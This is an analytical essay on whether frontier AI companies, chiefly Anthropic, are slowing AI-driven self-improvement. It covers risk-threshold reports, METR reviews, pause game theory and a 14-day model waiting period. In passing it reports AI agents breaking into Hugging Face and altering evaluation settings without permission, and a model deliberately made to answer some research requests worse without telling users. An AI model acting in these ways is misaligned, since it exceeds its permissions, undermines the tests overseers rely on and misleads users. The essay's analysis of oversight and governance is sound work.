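Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), however, Mowshowitz reads the company's share-offering documents as giving the founders lasting control through a special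 class of share, and he concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

Anthropic publishes its assessments in risk reports every three to six months. The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Claude was already scoring near the maximum on most of the tests.

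METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its argument. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. That possibility became important in the later dispute about the threshold, which was over whether progress had doubled while Anthropic still needed its researchers.

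In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa quotes a line from it: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". He also reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was technically consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the speed-up was safely below the threshold.

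The company's public position changed quickly over the next three months:

| Date (2026) | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Speed-up below two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share-offering filing | The company might recognise a major acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
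| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that models in use on 15 July had already crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Anthropic has determined that the threshold is met |

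The last two entries appear to conflict because one document is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on models it has yet to build, and wrote that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. It reported that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its research staff, so the determination concerns acceleration rather than full automation.

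METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the summer than the table suggests. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. METR mainly objected that Anthropic had understated how close it was to the threshold.

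Cotra made a stronger claim, based on METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The claim is reasonable if current progress is compared with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, which is how Cotra summarises the rule. But the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would now be without AI. METR's estimates imply that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace, so actual progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2/1.2). It would have to reach 2.4 times the old pace to meet this condition.

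On a strict reading, METR's best estimates put Anthropic somewhat short of the threshold in October. But the estimates are too rough to be conclusive, and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. The company could therefore reasonably conclude in November that it had met the threshold, even if measured progress was still below it.

Acting on expectations is sensible for this kind of risk because benchmark scores reflect research that finished months earlier. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But nobody outside the company can check the expectations. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them.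 Anthropic disclosed the determination in a revised document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it on the company's news or policy pages.

### What crossing the threshold changes

For Anthropic, crossing the threshold mainly changes security, monitoring and reporting. The company promises to

- fund ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
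- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems;
- assess its models systematically for harmful goals and habits, partly by studying their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes, who are paid for each flaw they find;
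- publish its progress in risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

These measures could make self-improvement safer. For example, an AI system that tried to sabotage its successor's training would be easier to catch if the company recorded and searched everything the system did. The measures might also slow research a little, because monitoring takes staff and computing power. But none of them limits how many AI agents work on research, how much computing power they use or how soon the next training run begins. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments.

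Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. At the same threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. AI systems already take part in safety assessments, and the August report includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. A company that had to make all these arguments before training its next model might well have to wait a long time, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

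Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of the policy, committing not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the change removed the part of the policy most likely to slow self-improvement.

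Anthropic's current policy promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures. It must then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

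Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful competitor, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Suppose Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model in March and thinks a rival with weak safeguards will do the same in April. Anthropic does not have to wait, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safety measures. Several companies are building models of similar ability, so the present situation is closer to this example than to either case in which Anthropic must delay.

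It is also unclear whether the November determination triggers these promises. They apply to a highly capable model, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 is not one. In the first situation, a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" could count, but the company has not said whether it expects to have a highly capable model that soon. It told investors only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it writes in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

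Outside review would not necessarily hold up development either. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must show the full report to an independent reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. If Anthropic had to wait for those comments, the review would lengthen a six-month development cycle by about a sixth. But Anthropic sends the report to reviewers up to a week after submitting it to the board and the trust, and only hopes that future outside reviews will finish before the board's. The trust can request an outside review before the threshold is reached. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time.

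Mowshowitz also expects companies to change thresholds once they have crossed them without obvious harm. Anthropic's two revisions this year don't prove him right, because the company gave reasons for them and made them before it announced that it had met the threshold. But a company that can redefine its own threshold and decide when the threshold is met can avoid a burdensome safeguard without breaking any rule.

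## Whether companies have held back self-improvement in practice

The safety policies leave most decisions about slowing down to the companies, so what the companies have done is better evidence. In 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said that AI development might have to slow. But before the end of November, no leading company is known to have restricted its own use of AI in research to slow self-improvement. Anthropic then announced two modest restrictions, and it is too early to know their effect.

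### What would count as a real check

A company holds back self-improvement if it delays a training run, forbids some use of AI in its research or withholds computing power from that research, and loses something as a result, such as time, revenue or part of its lead. Without such a loss, outsiders can't tell restraint from ordinary planning, because companies also postpone runs when chips arrive late or a method isn't ready.

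To hold back self-improvement, a company must also restrict a model's use in its own research. A late or limited release may prevent misuse by outsiders, but it does little to slow self-improvement while the company's researchers use the model to help build its successor. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff were already estimating how much Mythos Preview helped them, and the company unveiled the model in April, going by the dates in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

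No company has reported withholding computing power from automated research, and the published figures suggest the opposite. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $50 worth of coding agents a day in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

OpenAI's decision to abandon a training run was the closest thing to a real check before November. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, chief executive Sam Altman told a podcast that the company had stopped training the model involved, Semafor reported. That was a sacrifice if much of the training was already done, but OpenAI was responding to a security incident and could presumably give the chips to another model. It also did not cut back on using AI to do research. Its researchers' use of agents began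 its steepest climb in late July, which Willison guesses is when they got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Human review of AI-written code slows research down. Anthropic said in June that its staff were producing so much code with Claude that human review had become a bottleneck. Human review would count as deliberate restraint if the company kept it for safety after AI could do the job faster, but so far Anthropic has treated the delay as a problem to solve. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase, and Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is a good reason to use it, but moving reviews from people to Claude also reduces the delay.

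### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of a model for AI research, but only for its customers. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the document on their abilities and risks) explained that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic had therefore made Claude less effective at some tasks involved in building frontier language models, such as setting up pretraining, connecting large numbers of chips for training, or designing AI chips.

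Users would not have known when the limits applied. Fable 5 could openly hand forbidden requests about biology or hacking to another model, but it would keep answering those about AI development, only less well. Anthropic could make these answers worse by rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the network's internal numbers while it ran, or using a light form of fine-tuning. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of the organisations using the model.

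Researchers protested, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Willison objected to a model silently worsening its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. A scientist who got a poor answer could not have known whether the idea was bad or Claude had deliberately worsened the answer.

The limits would not have slowed Anthropic, which could still use its best model for its own research. They probably would not have slowed its largest rivals much, since those companies have their own strong models. The limits would have most affected researchers and smaller companies that rely on Claude. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the system card presented the limits partly as a way to enforce that rule. The policy therefore served the company's commercial interests as well as its stated aim.

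Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else gets access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was. That overstates the effect, because the leader could still make progress with its older models, and a rival could use the best model to build a better one. Howard doesn't want self-improvement slowed at all. But a company that believes its newest model makes AI research dangerously fast could begin by keeping that model out of its own research, a step Anthropic did not take in June.

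### Automated research as a goal

The companies are also trying to automate AI research. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and announced that it had met that goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and this public deadline gives its staff a reason to hurry.

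Anthropic has not published a date, but it has presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage. It began its share-offering roadshow on 10 November, the same day that its filing said it had met its own threshold for accelerating research. In the roadshow video, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown says Anthropic looks for "compute multipliers", the company's term for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Brown expects Anthropic to discover them faster as it approaches recursive self-improvement, with Claude finding multipliers entirely by itself. If investors buy shares partly because they expect this acceleration, slowing self-improvement will disappoint them.

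Other companies have made similar announcements. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with helping to build itself, and that Google DeepMind said one of its models had made its own training more efficient. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, August 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, October 2026), written for TIME, covered a report on how such companies are working to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

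These goals make it hard to believe that restraint explains why runaway self-improvement has not happened yet. The companies have tried to make AI do more of the research, and the effort seems to be working at Anthropic, where METR found progress about twice as fast as before. The goals don't prove that the companies are reckless, however, because automated researchers could also work on safety.

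### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's main reason for not stopping is competition. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave more time to deal with the consequences, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Anthropic, one company could stop immediately, but this would only change who was in the lead and would not start the wider public discussion that Anthropic thinks is missing.

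A coordinated pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks that checking would be difficult because training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. A large run is hard to hide from whoever owns the chips, but the owner may be the company hiding it.

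Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose that a company values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by continuing, whether the rival pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1). If the rival has the same preferences, both continue and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing together. Monitoring each other would not be enough to solve this, because either company would continue as soon as it saw the other stop. They would also need a penalty for breaking an agreement to pause.

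Anthropic's offer to pause once its rivals have verifiably paused implies that it values a joint pause more than leading alone, so the 3 and the 4 change places. Its best choice is then to do whatever its rival does, and a joint pause can last as long as each company can see that the other is keeping to it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Anthropic's emphasis on verification makes sense in such a game, if the company meant what it said and its rivals share its preferences.

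At least one company, Meta, is probably not holding back self-improvement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for a slowdown in July and argued that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions, Semafor reports. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, thinks there is no chance of a general slowdown, if only because Elon Musk would never agree to one. He also doubts that Anthropic's call for one was genuine. The two criticisms are related, because a company that promises to stop only if all the others do will never have to keep that promise if the others refuse.

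The essay's timing, days after Anthropic filed to go public, made critics more suspicious. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that people have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't affect whether the argument about competition is sound.

One weakness of the argument is that it assumes rivals would keep going at the same speed if the leader stopped. Rivals learn from the leader's methods and can repeat its results for much less than the original cost, so they would have less to copy if it slowed down. This effect may be small when two or three companies are almost level, as they are now.

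The argument is also much weaker against small measures than against a full halt. A company that stops for a year may well lose its lead, but it probably wouldn't lose it by keeping its newest model out of capabilities research for a few weeks. Anthropic could have done that in June without waiting for anyone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to Anthropic's argument that leading the field and behaving responsibly pushes other companies to improve their safety practices. He says Anthropic's progress also pushes them to build superintelligence faster, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in a footnote that setting an example from second place works to some extent, though less powerfully. If he is right, the case for staying in front depends on how much influence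 Anthropic would lose by falling slightly behind, which nobody has measured.

### From the July petition to Amodei's essay

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Meta's chief executive disagreed with the statement.

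The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports a common complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that AI companies could stop themselves. The complaint is fair to the executives who signed, since they control budgets and training schedules, but less fair to the other signatories. A company can replace an engineer who refuses to work on a training run, while a government could slow every company at once.

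In early September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had considered Anthropic the more careful of the two, but he now accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*).

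Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

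The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

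Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, which makes the promise more believable, but they don't delay anything themselves. Amodei also made clear that he was not proposing to halt training. The columnist Parmy Olson thought this was inadequate (*Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, 2026).

The first step went ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar arrangements for the whole industry. OpenAI decided to delay its share offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). That might ease the pressure from investors, but it does not limit research. Both companies released stronger models in November.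 After METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Scripps News contrasted this with the calls for a slowdown in its headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Most of the acceleration had happened before Amodei's essay, so it doesn't show that he broke a promise. But in the eleven weeks after the essay, there was no public sign that Anthropic had slowed its research.

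### A two-week wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced its first restrictions on its own research. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could lengthen over time. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

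Both measures fit the definition of a real check. One forbids a use of AI in research and the other delays a training run. Both should slow Anthropic down, but it is uncertain by how much.

The six-week delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because it can keep improving its methods in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as they roughly have in the past, they improve by about 13% in six weeks (3^(6/52) ≈ 1.13). If they now improve three times as fast, which is Cotra's upper estimate, the gain is about 46%. The January run would therefore produce a better model than the November run, and the chips can run experiments during the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was otherwise ready to start in November. The embedded evaluators might be able to find out, which would be a good test of how useful the evaluators are.

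The waiting period is short compared with the months that now separate frontier models. During it, Anthropic can still use its previous model for capabilities research and the new one for safety research. Since the 14 days begin after training, the rule as worded doesn't clearly cover unfinished versions of a model, which could be useful to researchers before training ends.

A fixed wait would matter more if the rest of the cycle became shorter. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each feedback delay, the time from an improvement in AI to the resulting gain in research. If the wait adds its full length to this delay and R is 1.5, the most that a lead can grow in a year is as follows:

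| Waiting period | Half-year delay | 44-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 29 |
| 14 days | 2.1 | 13 |
| 60 days | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

With a half-year delay, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If better methods cut the delay to 44 days, the same wait more than halves the limit, and a 90-day wait reduces it by nearly 90%. Better algorithms can shorten training runs but not a fixed wait, so a long enough wait could limit self-improvement even if training became very fast. These figures are only illustrative, since R is unknown and a company might use the wait for tests it would have run anyway.

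Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, a difference that Reuters pointed out. Parekh adds that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not expect the restrictions to ruin the company.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the right response is to stop the car. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. If self-improvement ran through six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

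Amodei's own estimate of the time needed supports this criticism. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, if spent on making it safe, could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take 26 models at 14 days per model, or about four at 90 days. Anthropic describes the short wait as an experiment and a small first step, and on these figures it is no more than that. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

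Restrictions like these also depend on AI systems staying within limits inside the company. OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026 its agents changed evaluation settings without permission.

### Orders from outside

Governments have interrupted AI companies more abruptly than they have interrupted themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

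The government imposed the 19-day withdrawal, so it should not count as evidence of Anthropic's caution, even though it lasted longer than the company's new waiting period. The government was also responding to a different danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks, and says that an administration that publicly opposes regulating AI improvised them. The order took the models away from customers, but nothing published indicates that it stopped Anthropic's researchers from using them to build the next ones. Still, it showed that a government can make a leading company withdraw a model at short notice, which weakens the claim that nobody could enforce a slowdown, at least within one country.

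Some members of Congress want to restrict self-improvement directly. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on only recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Neither proposal has become law.

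A narrower ban would leave companies free to build and sell AI for other purposes, and would bind every American developer at once, so no company would have to stop alone. But it is hard to decide what to prohibit. Reason describes the target as AI that builds better AI. In the broadest sense this already happens, as the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has said in remarks quoted by Transformer. A ban on all AI assistance would outlaw the way these companies now write most of their code. If the ban covered only fully automated research, today's acceleration would continue. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it limits when a company may use a new model, so no one has to decide how much of the research the model is doing.
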